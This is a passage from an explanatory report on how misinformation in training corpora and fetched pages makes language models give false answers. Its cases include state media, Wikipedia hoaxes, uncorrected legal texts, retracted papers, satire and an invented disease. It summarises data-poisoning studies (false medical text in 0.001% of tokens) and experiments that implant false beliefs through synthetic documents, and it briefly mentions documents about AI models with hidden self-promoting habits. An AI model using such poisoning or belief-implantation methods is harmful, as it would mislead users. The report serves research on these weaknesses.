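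This is a correlation between countries, and countries with a free press differ from others in many ways, including how much text their citizens put online. The researchers did rule out some explanations. The pattern remained when they replaced English with Spanish or Chinese as the comparison language. It also appeared only in questions about the country itself, so a language that is more positive about everything would not explain it.

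Companies had retired most of the models in the paper by the time Nature published it, so the researchers repeated their analyses with newer ones. They report in Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 shows the same relationship with press freedom across 38 countries. They also say they have no evidence that governments deliberately tried to influence language models in the past.

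A developer's decisions can have a stronger effect. When the researchers compared the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 with GPT-4o, DeepSeek's answers were more favourable to China on 99% of prompts, in English as well as Chinese. The comparison cannot separate the effect of DeepSeek's training text from the effects of its post-training or China's rules for AI companies.

### False medical text

In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (Nature Medicine, 2025), Alber, Yang and colleagues tested the effect of plainly false text. They trained models on copies of The Pile, an open corpus, in which they had replaced a small part of the text with medical misinformation.

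Replacing 0.001% of the training tokens with misinformation was enough to make a model more likely to give harmful medical answers. When the misinformation was about vaccines, harmful content rose by 4.8%. Clinicians judged the answers without knowing which model had written them. Because the models were otherwise trained in the same way, this is causal evidence that a small amount of false text in the training data can produce false answers.

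Ordinary web text probably contains a larger share of false claims than 0.001%, judging by the one error per 1,800 tokens that Gemini flagged in ClimbMix. But those errors are spread over every subject. The researchers' false text was about a few medical subjects, so it made up a much larger share of what the models read about them. Even a small amount of misinformation could matter on a narrow subject, because a model may have few other pages to learn from.

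The models trained on false text scored as well as those trained on clean text on standard medical benchmarks. Most of the benchmark questions are unrelated to the claims in the replaced text, so a developer relying on those scores would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

### The dispute over the Pravda network

The Pravda network is the best-known attempt to influence language models through the web. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, asked ten leading chatbots about false claims that the network had spread. Sadeghi (2025) reports in *AI and Data Voids* that the chatbots repeated the claims about a third of the time and often cited Pravda articles. Sadeghi is NewsGuard's editor for AI and foreign influence, and the company sells a product that helps AI developers block such claims, so it has a commercial interest in the problem.

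One of the false claims in her account is that a Danish F-16 instructor called Jepp Hansen died in a Russian strike on a Ukrainian city in January 2025. The Danish military said it had no F-16 instructor of that name, but several chatbots presented the story as fact. They probably found it through retrieval, because the strike had happened only weeks or months earlier. The chatbots did much better on well-covered events. When NewsGuard asked about the massacre in Bucha, every chatbot except DeepSeek correctly attributed it to Russia.

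Critics of the audit object to its prompts. NewsGuard puts each claim to a chatbot as a neutral question, as a question that assumes the claim is true, and as a request from someone who wants to spread it. Two of the three prompts therefore encourage a false answer, and all three concern claims NewsGuard already knows to be false. One-third is a reasonable estimate of how often chatbots fail under those conditions, but it is weak evidence of how often an ordinary user would get a false answer.

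Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, ran their own test on four chatbots and found much less repetition of disinformation, in about 5% of answers. The chatbots referred to Pravda sites in 8% of answers, usually with a warning that the source was unverified or disputed. The paper concludes that the chatbots cite Pravda when reliable pages on a subject are scarce (a data void), and that the network has not successfully manipulated the models. The test was small, and different questions could have given a different rate. It also provides little evidence about what newer models may learn from Pravda pages in training.

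Although their figures differ, both sides use the idea of data voids, and Sadeghi reports that chatbots do worse on obscure subjects and in languages with little reliable news. They mainly disagree about whether the Pravda network is responsible for the errors. NewsGuard's audit can't settle this because it did not compare the chatbots' answers with and without Pravda pages. The network also mostly republishes claims from Russian state media and other sources, so a chatbot could have found the same claims elsewhere. This seems to have happened in May 2025, when NewsGuard found that some chatbots had stopped citing Pravda sites but still repeated Russian claims from other unreliable sites.

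More direct evidence shows that fetched pages can change an answer. Li and colleagues gave models articles from different countries' state media and asked about territorial disputes. The answers moved towards the claims of the country whose articles the model had received, most strongly when the articles were in English and aimed at foreign readers. Because the researchers chose the articles, the study provides causal evidence about retrieval, though the claims were contested rather than plainly false.

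DFRLab's test of an older model was inconclusive, so it is still unknown whether Pravda has affected any model's weights. The network's English pages make up at most one item in 50,000 of a Common Crawl release, but the false medical text was only one token in 100,000. The comparison is rough, because developers filter Common Crawl, and because many other pages also cover the war in Ukraine. A model might learn more from Pravda on subjects that hardly anyone else writes about.

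Some developers have started to remove misinformation from training data as a precaution. *TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026) describes a model for 34 European languages whose developers blocked websites linked to Russian propaganda but still found propaganda in the remaining text. They then sorted the Russian documents into 200 groups by topic and deleted the groups with keywords related to geopolitics, history, war and LGBT subjects. Altogether this removed about 5% of the Russian documents.

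A topic-based filter also deletes accurate pages about the war, so the model has fewer reliable pages to learn from on the subjects that propaganda covers. Bergmanis and colleagues compared TildeOpen with similar models on benchmarks of grammar, reading and school or general knowledge, which do not measure whether the filter made TildeOpen's answers about the war more accurate.

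## What happens when encyclopedias, laws and scientific papers contain errors?

Developers who filter out bad websites still train on encyclopedias, official documents and scientific papers. These are probably more accurate than most of the web, but they also contain mistakes, and a mistake in them can influence a model more than the same mistake on a blog.

### Why reference sources count for more than their size

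Developers don't have to use each source in proportion to its size. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, gives the mixture for a training run of 300 billion tokens:

| Source | Average times GPT-3 saw each token | Share of the training mix | Tokens available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.4 | 3% | 3 billion |
| WebText2 (web pages) | 2.9 | 22% | 19 billion |
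| Books1 | 1.9 | 8% | 12 billion |
| Common Crawl, filtered | 0.44 | 60% | 410 billion |
| Books2 | 0.43 | 8% | 55 billion |

Wikipedia made up 0.6% of the available text but 3% of the training mix, so a sentence from Wikipedia appeared in training nearly eight times as often as one from Common Crawl. OpenAI chose this weighting because it considered Wikipedia and some other sources to be of higher quality, and it accepted a little overfitting to the repeated text.

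Some developers give Wikipedia less weight, and its share of Olmo 3's mix is far smaller. But other websites are free to reuse Wikipedia's text, so it also enters training corpora through them. The Chinese corpus that Waight and colleagues searched contained more than three times as many documents with Wikipedia text as pages from Wikipedia itself.

When people copy text, they also copy its errors. In July 2008 Dylan Breves, a 17-year-old student, added a made-up name to the Wikipedia article on the coati, a relative of the raccoon, writing that it was also known as a Brazilian aardvark. Walsh (2014), in *The Invention Of The Brazilian Aardvark*, recounts that when Breves searched for the phrase about a year later, he found hundreds of other websites about coatis. The name later appeared in the Independent and the Daily Mail.

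Reference sources also affect which other pages a model is trained on. For GPT-3, OpenAI filtered Common Crawl by how closely its pages resembled a set of high-quality reference texts. A page written like an encyclopedia article probably has a better chance of passing such a filter.

### Wikipedia pages that contradict each other

Counting the errors in Wikipedia is hard because it requires a more reliable source for every subject. *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues, 2025) instead counts facts that conflict with another part of Wikipedia, which is easier. If two statements contradict each other, at least one must be wrong.

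Their system, CLAIRE, combines a language model with a search engine for a fixed copy of Wikipedia. It checks one short statement at a time, such as "Lúcio Costa was 29 years old in 1936", which comes from the article on the architect Oscar Niemeyer:

1. CLAIRE searches Wikipedia for passages related to the statement.
2. The language model reads the passages and decides what to search for next. It can also look up how two people with similar names differ, or explain an unfamiliar term.
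3. After several rounds, the model gives the statement a score between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to conflict with another passage.
4. A person reads the evidence and makes the final decision.

In this case, Costa's own article gives his date of birth as February 1902, so he was 34.

Semnani and colleagues drew 700 facts at random from the English Wikipedia of November 2024. Their tool CLAIRE flagged 44 of them, and the researchers confirmed that 23 contradicted another passage. That is 3.3%, with a margin of error of 1.7 percentage points at 99% confidence. If this rate holds for the whole encyclopedia, between 37.6 million and 121.9 million of its facts contradict other passages. The researchers call 3.3% a lower bound because CLAIRE may have missed some contradictions.

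The share of facts that are false could be lower than 3.3%, because some of the 23 facts may be correct and the passages that contradict them wrong. It could also be higher, because the count leaves out every error that no other page contradicts.

Many contradictions are small. In a separate collection of 331 contradictory facts, mostly from articles that Wikipedia's editors consider important, 54.7% were disagreements about numbers. In 23.0% of the 331, the two numbers differed by just one, often in a date. Others were disagreements about how to define a term. Semnani and colleagues also report figures of 17.7% for history and 5.6% for mathematics, but 23 confirmed cases are too few to rank subjects. Both figures are above the overall rate, so they probably measure something else.

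A person has to check CLAIRE's results because it makes mistakes. It sometimes confused people who share a name, treated rounding as a contradiction, or compared figures from different years. On facts that people had already labelled, its score ranked a contradictory fact above a consistent one about 75% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

Contradictions also occur between Wikipedia's language editions, whose editors write and update them independently. *Factual Inconsistencies in Multilingual Wikipedia Tables* (Cappa, Kong and colleagues, 2025) compares tables from the English, German, Chinese, Italian and Dutch versions of nine geography articles. The Chinese edition gave the death rate on the mountain K2 as 29.5%, and the Italian edition gave 26.5%. The German edition listed 80 deaths in 302 ascents. Cappa and colleagues treat this as a third answer, 26.4%, but 80 out of 302 rounds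 to 26.5%, the Italian figure.

They also found two heights for Mount Everest, 8,849 metres in the English edition and 8,848 in another. They attribute the difference to the mountain's growth of about 2 millimetres a year. At that rate it would take 500 years to add a metre, so a newer survey is a more likely reason.

This small pilot study shows that a table can be wrong, out of date or incomplete in one language but not in another, though it does not estimate how often the editions disagree. A multilingual model may train on all of these versions.

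### Hoaxes and circular citation

Some errors in Wikipedia are deliberate. Kumar, West and Leskovec (2016), in *Disinformation on the Web*, studied 21,218 articles that Wikipedia's editors had flagged as hoaxes and then deleted. Volunteers check new articles soon after they appear, and editors flagged 90% of the hoaxes within an hour of that check. About 1% survived for more than a year. A hoax that survived the first day had an 18% chance of lasting at least another year.

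Most hoaxes also had few readers. Among the 1,175 that lasted at least a week, the median hoax received three views a day, though 1% received 100 or more. In a smaller sample, 84% of the hoaxes had at most one source of incoming visits, such as a search engine or a link from another page, and 7% had five or more. But a few hoaxes were very successful, including an article about an imaginary war, the "Bicholim conflict", which held Wikipedia's "good article" status for about five years.

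These figures cover only the hoaxes that editors caught. They leave out false sentences in otherwise accurate articles, such as the sentence about the Brazilian aardvark, because Wikipedia has no way to tag a single sentence as a hoax.

Hoaxes are hard to recognise from their text. Kumar and colleagues showed people a hoax next to a genuine article and asked them to pick the hoax without searching the web. People chose correctly 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A classifier reached 86% on the same articles, but it also used information such as how often other articles had previously mentioned the subject and how experienced the author was. Borkakoty and Espinosa-Anke (2024), in *HOAXPEDIA*, collected 311 hoax articles and also detected hoaxes better from edit histories than from the articles' content. A corpus filter that scores only text does not have this information.

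A hoax becomes harder still to detect when other publications repeat it. Journalists may copy a false claim from Wikipedia, and an editor can then cite their articles as evidence for it. This is called circular citation. According to BBC's *Alan MacMasters*, a false claim about who invented the toaster spread in this way:

1. In February 2012 a university lecturer warned a class not to use Wikipedia as a source, and mentioned that a friend had named himself there as the inventor of the toaster. A student called Alex changed the name to that of his classmate Alan MacMasters, and wrote that MacMasters had invented it in Edinburgh in 1893.
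2. The Daily Mirror then included MacMasters' toaster in a list of British inventions.
3. In February 2013 Alex created a Wikipedia article about MacMasters, with a photograph of himself that he had edited to look old.
4. He added more claims, including that MacMasters had worked on lighting for the London Underground. When the media repeated his claims, he cited their reports in the article.
5. More than a dozen books named MacMasters as the inventor. In 2018 the Bank of England included him in a list of 989 scientists whom the public had nominated for the £50 note.
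6. In July 2022 a 15-year-old pupil noticed that the photograph looked edited and posted about it on Reddit. Wikipedia's editors nominated the article for deletion within a day of learning about it, and in September they redirected it to a page about hoaxes.

The first commercially successful electric toaster was probably the one that Frank Shailor submitted for a patent in 1909, on behalf of General Electric.

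By 2022, a corpus could have contained an encyclopedia article, newspaper stories and books that all named MacMasters. They looked like independent sources but came from a single edit. CLAIRE looks for contradictions, so it would not have flagged the claim if Wikipedia's other pages agreed with it. The article was online when OpenAI was collecting GPT-3's training data, so GPT-3 was probably trained on it about three times. Deleting the article in 2022 did not remove it from corpora that already contained it or change the books.

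### Corrections that don't reach the corpus

Laws, technical standards and scientific papers have formal procedures for correcting errors. The European Union publishes corrigenda, which are notices correcting the text of an act. The editors of the RFCs, the documents that define many internet standards, publish lists of verified errors. Journals retract papers they no longer consider reliable. But the original text usually remains available, and a corpus may contain it without the correction.

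Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, measured how often this happens. Gracia preregistered the study, writing down the method and expected result of each step before running it. Each EU error was corrected in a single language version (French, Italian or English).

| What Gracia searched for | Where | Number searched for | Found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected errors in EU acts | EurlexResources, a collection of EU legal texts | 2,082 | 1,989 still uncorrected (95.5%) |
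| Corrected errors in EU acts | FineWeb-2, Italian and French pages | 1,764 | at least 124 copied (7.0%) |
| Verified errors in RFCs | a sample of FineWeb, in English | 2,321 | at least 60 copied (2.6%) |
| Retracted papers | peS2o, a corpus of scientific papers | 38,422 | about 12,200 (32%) |

The 95.5% follows almost directly from how EurlexResources was compiled, since it contains EU acts as first published, and Gracia found no corrigenda among the 337,204 documents he checked. The web figures are minimum counts, because he read at most five pages for each correction. Of the 124 errors he found on the web, 113 were on sites other than the EU's.

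How much these errors matter depends on what the corrections changed. In a random sample of 100 corrections from EurlexResources, 46 changed the meaning, a figure, a cross-reference, the responsible authority or the scope of a rule. Scope is the most debatable of these categories, and 20 corrections remain without it. In one serious case, the French text of a 2002 directive required employers to keep certain records for at least one year, and the corrigendum changed this to two years.

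One of the 60 errors counted in internet standards gives a code in a network protocol as 51 when it should be 53. The count depends on how one dates a correction. Gracia counted a copy only if the crawler had fetched the page more than a month after someone reported the error. When he instead used the date on which the editors last updated the entry, only two of the 60 errors remained, mostly because a migration in 2019 had updated many entries at once.

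Not every retracted paper is false, and one retracted for plagiarism may well be accurate. Among the retracted papers found in peS2o, journals cited errors or unreliable results for 27%, plagiarism for 11%, and falsified or fabricated data for 7%. Still, 79% of a sample of these papers had no mention of the retraction in the corpus. Later papers can also repeat their findings. In a random sample of 397 retracted papers, 53% were cited at least once a year or more after the retraction.

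Gracia then tested whether models repeat the errors. He wrote 59 questions whose answers differ between the published and the corrected text of an EU act, and put them to five models, ranging from Mistral 7B to Qwen3 235B, without giving them any documents. Of the 295 answers, 167 matched neither version, and in one the model said it did not know. Of the remaining 127 answers, 57 (45%) gave the erroneous version.

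That result alone does not show that the models had learned the errors, because a model choosing at random between the two versions would be wrong half the time. The uncertainty is also large, with a range of 31% to 60% after accounting for all five models answering the same questions. The models gave the erroneous version in 53% of these answers when the correction concerned scope, and in 32% when it concerned anything else.

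A second test supports the guessing explanation. Gracia showed the models both versions of each passage and asked which one applied. They picked the corrected version 53.4% of the time, and naming the act made no difference. The four larger models mostly picked whichever passage came second. When Gracia labelled each passage with its date and marked one as the corrigendum, these four picked the corrected version 99% to 100% of the time, but Mistral 7B did so only 65% of the time.

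The models could use information about which version was current, but did not seem to have it in their weights. Gracia suggests labeling documents in corpora with this information. His test shows that a label in the prompt works, though the prompt made the right choice fairly obvious. It does not show whether a label in the training data would help.

Gracia also tested whether training on legal text has a direct effect. He compared a model trained on a legal corpus that includes EurlexResources with the model it was built from, and measured which version of each passage each model assigned a higher probability. He predicted that the legal model would favor the erroneous version at least 5 percentage points more often than the original model. The legal model favored it in 53.0% of pairs and the original model in 54.6%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The study therefore shows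 that corpora contain uncorrected text, but not that this text caused the models' wrong answers.

The exact percentages need independent confirmation. A single AI model, Anthropic's Claude, made nearly all the readings and judgments, and a law student reviewed only some examples. Six of Gracia's accuracy checks failed, including the first check of the EurlexResources search, which passed a new check after he changed the search rule. The 59 questions had no comparison group of passages that never needed correction. Gracia co-founded a company that develops the measurement tool, so he has a commercial interest in the problem, although he published the failures and his data.

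### Retracted papers in models' answers

A model trained on a retracted paper may also have been trained on text about the retraction. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three open models the titles and abstracts of 161 retracted papers and asked whether each had been retracted. The models could not search the web. He chose papers that had attracted a lot of attention and been retracted at least nine months before the models' knowledge cutoffs, so that there was a good chance their training data covered the retractions.

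The three models described 82% to 88% of the papers as not retracted. They often explained that the title and abstract did not mention a retraction, as if the question were about the supplied text. However, they had learned something about which papers were retracted. All three correctly identified the same 14 papers, while independent guesses at their individual rates would have produced less than one such match. When they reported a retraction, the reasons they gave were usually wrong. One model attributed the retraction of a superconductivity paper to concerns about data fabrication, which the official notice does not mention.

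The models wrongly reported a retraction in about 0.1% of their usable answers about unretracted papers. Thelwall's prompt may have encouraged them to use only the text, so a different prompt might draw out more of the information they hold.

Access to the web does not reliably solve the problem. In *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026) tested nine free AI tools on 15 retracted papers. They asked each tool for an overview of the topic, a list of relevant articles, a summary of the paper, whether it had been retracted, and why. The best tool, ChatGPT 5, got all five answers right for 8 of the 15 papers. SciSpace, ScienceOS and Consensus, which are made for research, did so for none. The scoring was strict, since describing a paper as "heavily criticized" counted as wrong. Labenbacher and colleagues could not determine whether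 the tools had failed to find the retraction notices or had found them but failed to use them.

*AI misuse of retracted literature* describes a test with 93 questions, each about a retracted paper on stem cells. ChatGPT-4o based its answer on a retracted paper 74 times, Grok 3 did so 53 times and DeepSeek once. DeepSeek's number may be low because it didn't find the papers, not because it was cautious, since ChatGPT was also the best at working out which paper a question referred to.

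### When the reference answer is wrong

Errors in reference sources also affect how researchers measure hallucination. Many tests of factual accuracy take their reference answers from Wikipedia or from Wikidata, its companion database. If a reference answer is wrong, the test marks the true answer as incorrect and gives credit to models that have learned the same error. For example, a test based on the 2018 version of Wikipedia could have accepted Alan MacMasters as the inventor of the toaster and marked Frank Shailor wrong.

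Semnani and colleagues used CLAIRE to look for contradictions within Wikipedia that affect two well-known datasets. AmbigQA contains questions that are each supposed to have a unique answer, but in 4.0% of its examples, the answer conflicted with another passage in the same copy of Wikipedia. FEVEROUS contains claims that people have labelled as supported or refuted by Wikipedia. Of the claims labelled "supported", 7.3% conflicted with other evidence in Wikipedia, so the label depended on which page the annotator had read. One such claim concerned the date of a French noble title, which a Wikipedia table put 23 years too early.

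These percentages do not measure how many reference answers are wrong, because the conflicting passage may be the mistaken one. If half of the 4.0% are wrong, a model that knew every correct answer would score 98%, and a model that had also memorised the errors could score 100%. Such errors matter little when models score 50%, but they can change which of two very accurate models ranks first.

The same problem can affect research on the causes of false claims. Ravichander and colleagues, for example, had to know the correct fact to label an error as Type A. If their reference was wrong, they could have recorded a true answer as a hallucination. A reference can also be out of date, or correctly describe a different subject with the same name, as with the two Victoria Parks.

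Checking the reference answers against original sources would help, though in law the original publication may itself contain the error. Checking is also slow. Annotators for Semnani and colleagues needed an average of 6.5 minutes to label each fact, even though CLAIRE had already collected the evidence. At that rate, one person would need about 108 hours to check a test of 1,000 questions.

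## Why do satire, jokes and fiction come back as facts?

Unlike errors in an encyclopedia, satire, jokes and novels mislead few people, because people can usually tell that they are not meant as fact. Readers see the name of a satirical newspaper, the other jokes in a comment thread, or the cover of a novel. A language model may receive text from these sources without those cues.

### How the warning gets lost

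Training text can lose the context that marks it as satire, a joke or fiction. When developers extract the main text of a web page, they can remove a newspaper's name along with the menus. When someone copies an article to another website, the copy lacks the original masthead. Developers cut long documents into pieces that fit the model's input, often a few thousand tokens, so only the first piece of a novel includes its title page. Rewriting can also remove this context, for example if one of Olmo 3's flashcards restates a Reddit joke as fact.

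Even if a warning stays in the training text, the model still learns to predict the claim that follows it. Suppose a satirical article reports that Norvale Pumps has appointed a goose as finance director. If w is the warning and c is the claim, the training loss on the warning followed by the claim is −log p(w) − log p(c | w). Reducing the second term makes the claim more probable after the warning. This loss does not determine how probable the claim should be without the warning, for instance when a user asks who Norvale's finance director is. But the model uses the same weights in both cases, so training that makes the claim more probable after the warning can also make it more probable without it.

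If the warning w comes at the end of the page, after the claim c, the loss is −log p(c) − log p(w | c). The model then learns to predict the claim without first seeing a warning. At best, it also learns to add the warning after repeating the claim.

### Glue on pizza and edible rocks

In May 2024 Google gave all its US users AI Overviews, which are AI-written answers above the search results. Fortune (2024) reported that one of them recommended eating "the right rocks" for their minerals, and another suggested mixing glue into pizza sauce. The rock advice came from an article in The Onion, a satirical newspaper, that recommended at least one small rock a day, according to PC Gamer. MediaPost's *Google Blames 'Data Voids' For Nonsensical Search Results* attributes some of the strange answers to decade-old spoof comments.

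Google says in *AI Overviews* that both errors came from web pages its search system had found. Hardly anyone had searched for how many rocks to eat, and few pages discussed the question seriously. But a company that makes geological software had republished the satirical article on its website, and the AI Overview linked to that copy. The article probably looks more serious on a geology site than in The Onion. The glue suggestion came from jokes on discussion forums.

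Both claims therefore came through retrieval. Google's account is better evidence than the link beneath the answer because Google can check which pages its system used. But Google also has an interest in how people describe the errors. Its post says that AI Overviews generally don't "hallucinate", which is true only if "hallucinate" excludes copying false statements from a page.

The forum jokes were old enough to be in many training corpora as well, so some models may have learned them. Google limited satire, humour and user-generated content in AI Overviews and stopped showing the overviews for some nonsensical questions, but these fixes did not address what models may have learned in training.

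### The disease that never existed

In 2024 Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team invented an eyelid condition called bixonimania to test whether language models could filter out misinformation. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, they published two blog posts and two preprints, which are papers that have not been peer reviewed. The preprints were full of clues that they were fake. The lead author's name translates to "lying loser", the acknowledgements thanked colleagues at the Starship Enterprise, and at least one of the papers stated that it was made up.

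Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT all presented bixonimania as a real disease in April 2024. The dates make it very unlikely that this was a failure of training data, though people often describe it as one. The first two dates below come from *Πάσχετε από bixonimania;* (2026) in the Greek newspaper To Vima, and the others from Straight Arrow News' *The truth behind a medical condition that never existed*.

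| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 2024 | Osmanovic Thunström begins the project |
| 13 April 2024 | Copilot describes bixonimania as an intriguing and relatively rare condition |
| 26 April 2024 | The first preprint appears |
| Several weeks later | The second preprint appears |

If these dates are right, Copilot answered 13 days before the first preprint, so its source was probably one of the blog posts. If the claim had come from the model's weights, Microsoft or its supplier would have had to collect the post, train a model on it and release that model within about six weeks. Retrieval is a much simpler explanation, because Copilot was part of the Bing search engine.

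A model can also invent a description of a disease when a user supplies the name, which could account for some of the answers. But Smithsonian magazine notes that others came from questions about discoloured eyelids and blue light, and a model is unlikely to produce the word "bixonimania" by itself. The case for retrieval still depends on the dates, because the reports quote the chatbots' answers but not logs of the pages they fetched.

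According to the nursing website article *‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake Disease*, three researchers at a medical institute in India then cited the preprints in a paper in Cureus, a peer-reviewed journal that later retracted the paper. The paper appeared to be serious and lacked the preprints' clues that the disease was fake. A model trained on it could learn that bixonimania is real, much as it could have learned the false story of Alan MacMasters from books that repeated the toaster hoax.

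By 2026, however, the web also held many articles about the hoax. Straight Arrow News asked Gemini, Claude and ChatGPT about dark circles and sore eyes, and none mentioned bixonimania. When it asked directly whether the symptoms could be bixonimania, all three said the disease was not real. Shortly before, Nature had found that Perplexity still described it as an emerging disease. The chatbots may have improved because they found the articles through search or because newer models had trained on them, but we can't tell which from their answers alone.

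### Training on text that is labelled false

Neither case shows what a model learns from a false document with a warning attached. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Believe It or Not*, using 24 false claims that ranged from plausible ones, such as a golfer turning down a move to a rival league, to "egregious" ones, such as gravity following an inverse cube law. For each claim, a language model wrote 40,000 documents that treated the claim as true, including news stories, textbooks and academic papers. The researchers mixed these with an equal number of ordinary web pages and trained Meta's Llama 3.3 70B further on the mixture.

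The researchers then asked the trained model open questions about the subject, and a second model judged whether each answer matched the false claim or the true fact. They use "belief" to describe answers that agree with the false claim. In most of the experiments, the false answers persisted. Telling the model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense reduced them only slightly.

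In further experiments the researchers put a warning at the top of every document. The shortest said that the document was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. A second version also listed which details were false, and a third called the text a fake document from "Makebelievistan". The warnings reduced belief in the egregious claims but had little or no effect on the more plausible ones.

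The trained model's answers therefore did not reflect the warnings. When the researchers showed models the documents and asked whether they were trustworthy, the models easily found the warning and recognised that the text was false. But a user who later asks about golf does not supply the document, so the model would have to recall the warning from its weights along with the claim.

Even a meaningless label can affect when a model brings up a claim. In the main experiments, every document began with an arbitrary marker that the researchers did not train the model to produce. Without the marker and the added web pages, models mentioned the false claim when answering unrelated questions. With both, the claim was less conspicuous because models mostly mentioned it only when it was relevant, but they still answered the relevant questions wrongly.

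One kind of label, an instruction to pretend, worked much better. The researchers trained a model on conversations instead of documents, and each conversation began with an instruction that listed the false facts, identified them as false, and told the model to pretend they were true. When the researchers removed the instruction after training, the model no longer gave the false answers. Slocum and colleagues suggest that the training had changed how the model plays a role without changing its ordinary answers.

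The same approach was less effective with documents. An instruction to pretend, placed at the top of each document, prevented belief in the egregious claims but did not fully prevent belief in the others. Pretraining corpora consist mostly of documents, so this result probably applies more closely to a novel or a satirical article.

How a warning is phrased may also matter. In an informal experiment on the forum LessWrong, gabeorosan found that simply stating that a document was false had little effect. The model's belief in the claim fell significantly when the text was attributed to a known fiction author, or when a credible expert said that the claim was wrong. gabeorosan guesses that these framings are more like ordinary text, where few pages begin with a statement that they are false. The post summarizes early results, so it is a weaker source than the experiments by Slocum and colleagues,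 but the explanation is plausible.

These experiments use far more repetition than a joke normally gets. In the tests by Slocum and colleagues, models usually began to give the false answers after 2,000 to 10,000 documents (1 to 5 million tokens), all supporting the same claim. The documents also came last in training, as in the state-media experiments by Waight and colleagues. The results show that a warning can fail when thousands of documents repeat a claim, but not that one article in The Onion measurably changes a model's weights.

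### Famous fiction is usually safe

Models are generally good at recognising well-known fiction. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues, 2026) measured this by giving models sentences such as "Is Tavoxidine real or fictional? It is" and comparing the probabilities they gave to "real" and "fictional" as the next word. Before any extra training, Qwen3-14B gave Harry Potter a 1% chance of being real and the Tyrell Corporation, the company in *Blade Runner*, 3%. On average, the chance it gave of being real was about 85 percentage points higher for real people, companies and things than for famous fictional ones.

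Models may confuse famous fiction with fact less often because so many other texts describe it as fiction. Reviews, encyclopedia articles and fan sites describe Harry Potter as a character in a series of novels, so a model does not need the book itself to be labelled as fiction. A little-known novel has few such pages. If models learn from other documents that a story is fictional, that would also help explain why naming a known author worked better than simply stating that a text was false.

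Training can damage a model's ability to tell fiction from fact. Nutter and colleagues trained models on synthetic documents that treated invented companies and products as real. The documents described AI models with hidden habits, such as promoting themselves, and were unrelated to the fictional things in the test. Afterwards, Qwen3-14B gave Harry Potter a 55% chance of being real and the Tyrell Corporation 53%. Across four such sets of documents, the average gap between the probabilities it gave to real things and to famous fictional ones shrank from 85 points to 39. In Llama 3.3 70B, the gap shrank from 87 to 50.

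The damage depended on when the training took place. These models had already been post-trained before they were trained on the documents. The researchers also trained a version of Qwen3-14B that had only been pretrained, then added the resulting change in its weights to the post-trained model. The combined model assigned a 25% probability to Harry Potter being real. Fabricated text in an ordinary pretraining corpus may therefore do less harm than the first result suggests, because post-training comes later. Starting each document with a marker also helped. In one test, it reduced the probability assigned to famous fictional things being real from 52% to 26%.

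Nutter and colleagues also ask directly whether something is real, which is the easiest way to get a model to use what it has learned about fiction. A model that correctly identifies a novel's hero as fictional could still present a detail from the novel as fact when asked about the town where it is set. Their questions would not detect this error.

Novels may also affect models in a less traceable way. *Generative AI & Fictionality* (2026) examined how fiction in the training data affected BERT, an early language model from Google. The main effect was on how the model produced characters, and the paper argues that fiction helps models invent people who are plausible but not real. If so, a novel can contribute to a fabricated biography even when none of the biography's claims appear in the novel. BERT is much smaller than today's chatbots and fills in missing words instead of writing long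 answers, so it is uncertain how far the finding applies to them.

### Which claims get through

As with the false medical text, a model learns a claim more easily when few other documents cover its subject. Bixonimania was a new word, so no older page could contradict claims about it. But the name alone would not have made it convincing. Qwen3-14B gave the invented names in Nutter and colleagues' documents a 25% chance of being real before it was trained on those documents, and 95% afterward.

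Plausibility also matters a great deal when a claim enters through training. Slocum and colleagues had the original model choose between the true and false versions of each claim and recorded the probability it gave to the false one. That probability predicted fairly well how strongly the model would adopt the claim after training, with an r² of about 0.6 on most of their measures (1 would be a perfect prediction), although the test included only 24 claims.

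The evidence on tone is weaker. Mahmud Omar, a researcher at Harvard Medical School whom To Vima cites, says that models are more likely to produce false information when a text resembles a medical study than a social-media post. Slocum and colleagues found that belief fell somewhat when they replaced technical language with everyday wording, but this also made the documents more generic, so tone may not explain the drop. The glue advice came from informal forum comments, so a serious tone cannot be necessary for a model to repeat a false claim.

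The advice to eat rocks is about as implausible as the claims that models were least likely to pick up in training, particularly when the documents carried a warning. It still got into Google's answer because the system wrote that answer from a page it had fetched, and the model followed the page whatever it had learned about the dangers of swallowing rocks.

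## What does a model learn when its documents contradict each other?

Most false claims, unlike the first ones about bixonimania, appear in the same corpus as correct ones. Two documents may give different opening years for the same bridge or different inventors of the toaster, and training on both adjusts the same weights. If those weights end up supporting incompatible answers to one question, the model has an intra-memory conflict.

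Nobody can read a conflict in a model's knowledge directly from its weights. *Where Knowledge Collides* (Pham, Borkakoty and Hou, 2026) describes the symptom as different responses to similar questions, caused mainly by inconsistent training data.

### Why probabilities follow the documents

Suppose that 100 documents mention the year a bridge opened. Seventy give 1931 and thirty give 1934, and the words before the year are the same in all of them. Let p be the probability that the model gives to 1931, with the remaining 1 − p on 1934. The average loss on the year is

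L(p) = −0.7 log p − 0.3 log(1 − p)

The slope of this curve is −0.7/p + 0.3/(1 − p), which is zero when p = 0.7. The curve bends upwards everywhere, so this is its lowest point. This is why, in the Norvale Pumps example, the model that split its probability 70 to 30 had a lower loss than the one that was almost certain.

Training reaches this point through many small adjustments. Each document raises the score of the year it contains by an amount proportional to the probability the model gave to other years. At p = 0.5, the seventy documents push towards 1931 with a total force of 70 × 0.5 = 35, and the thirty push back with 30 × 0.5 = 15, so p rises. At p = 0.7, the two forces are equal, since 70 × 0.3 and 30 × 0.7 are both 21, and p stops changing.

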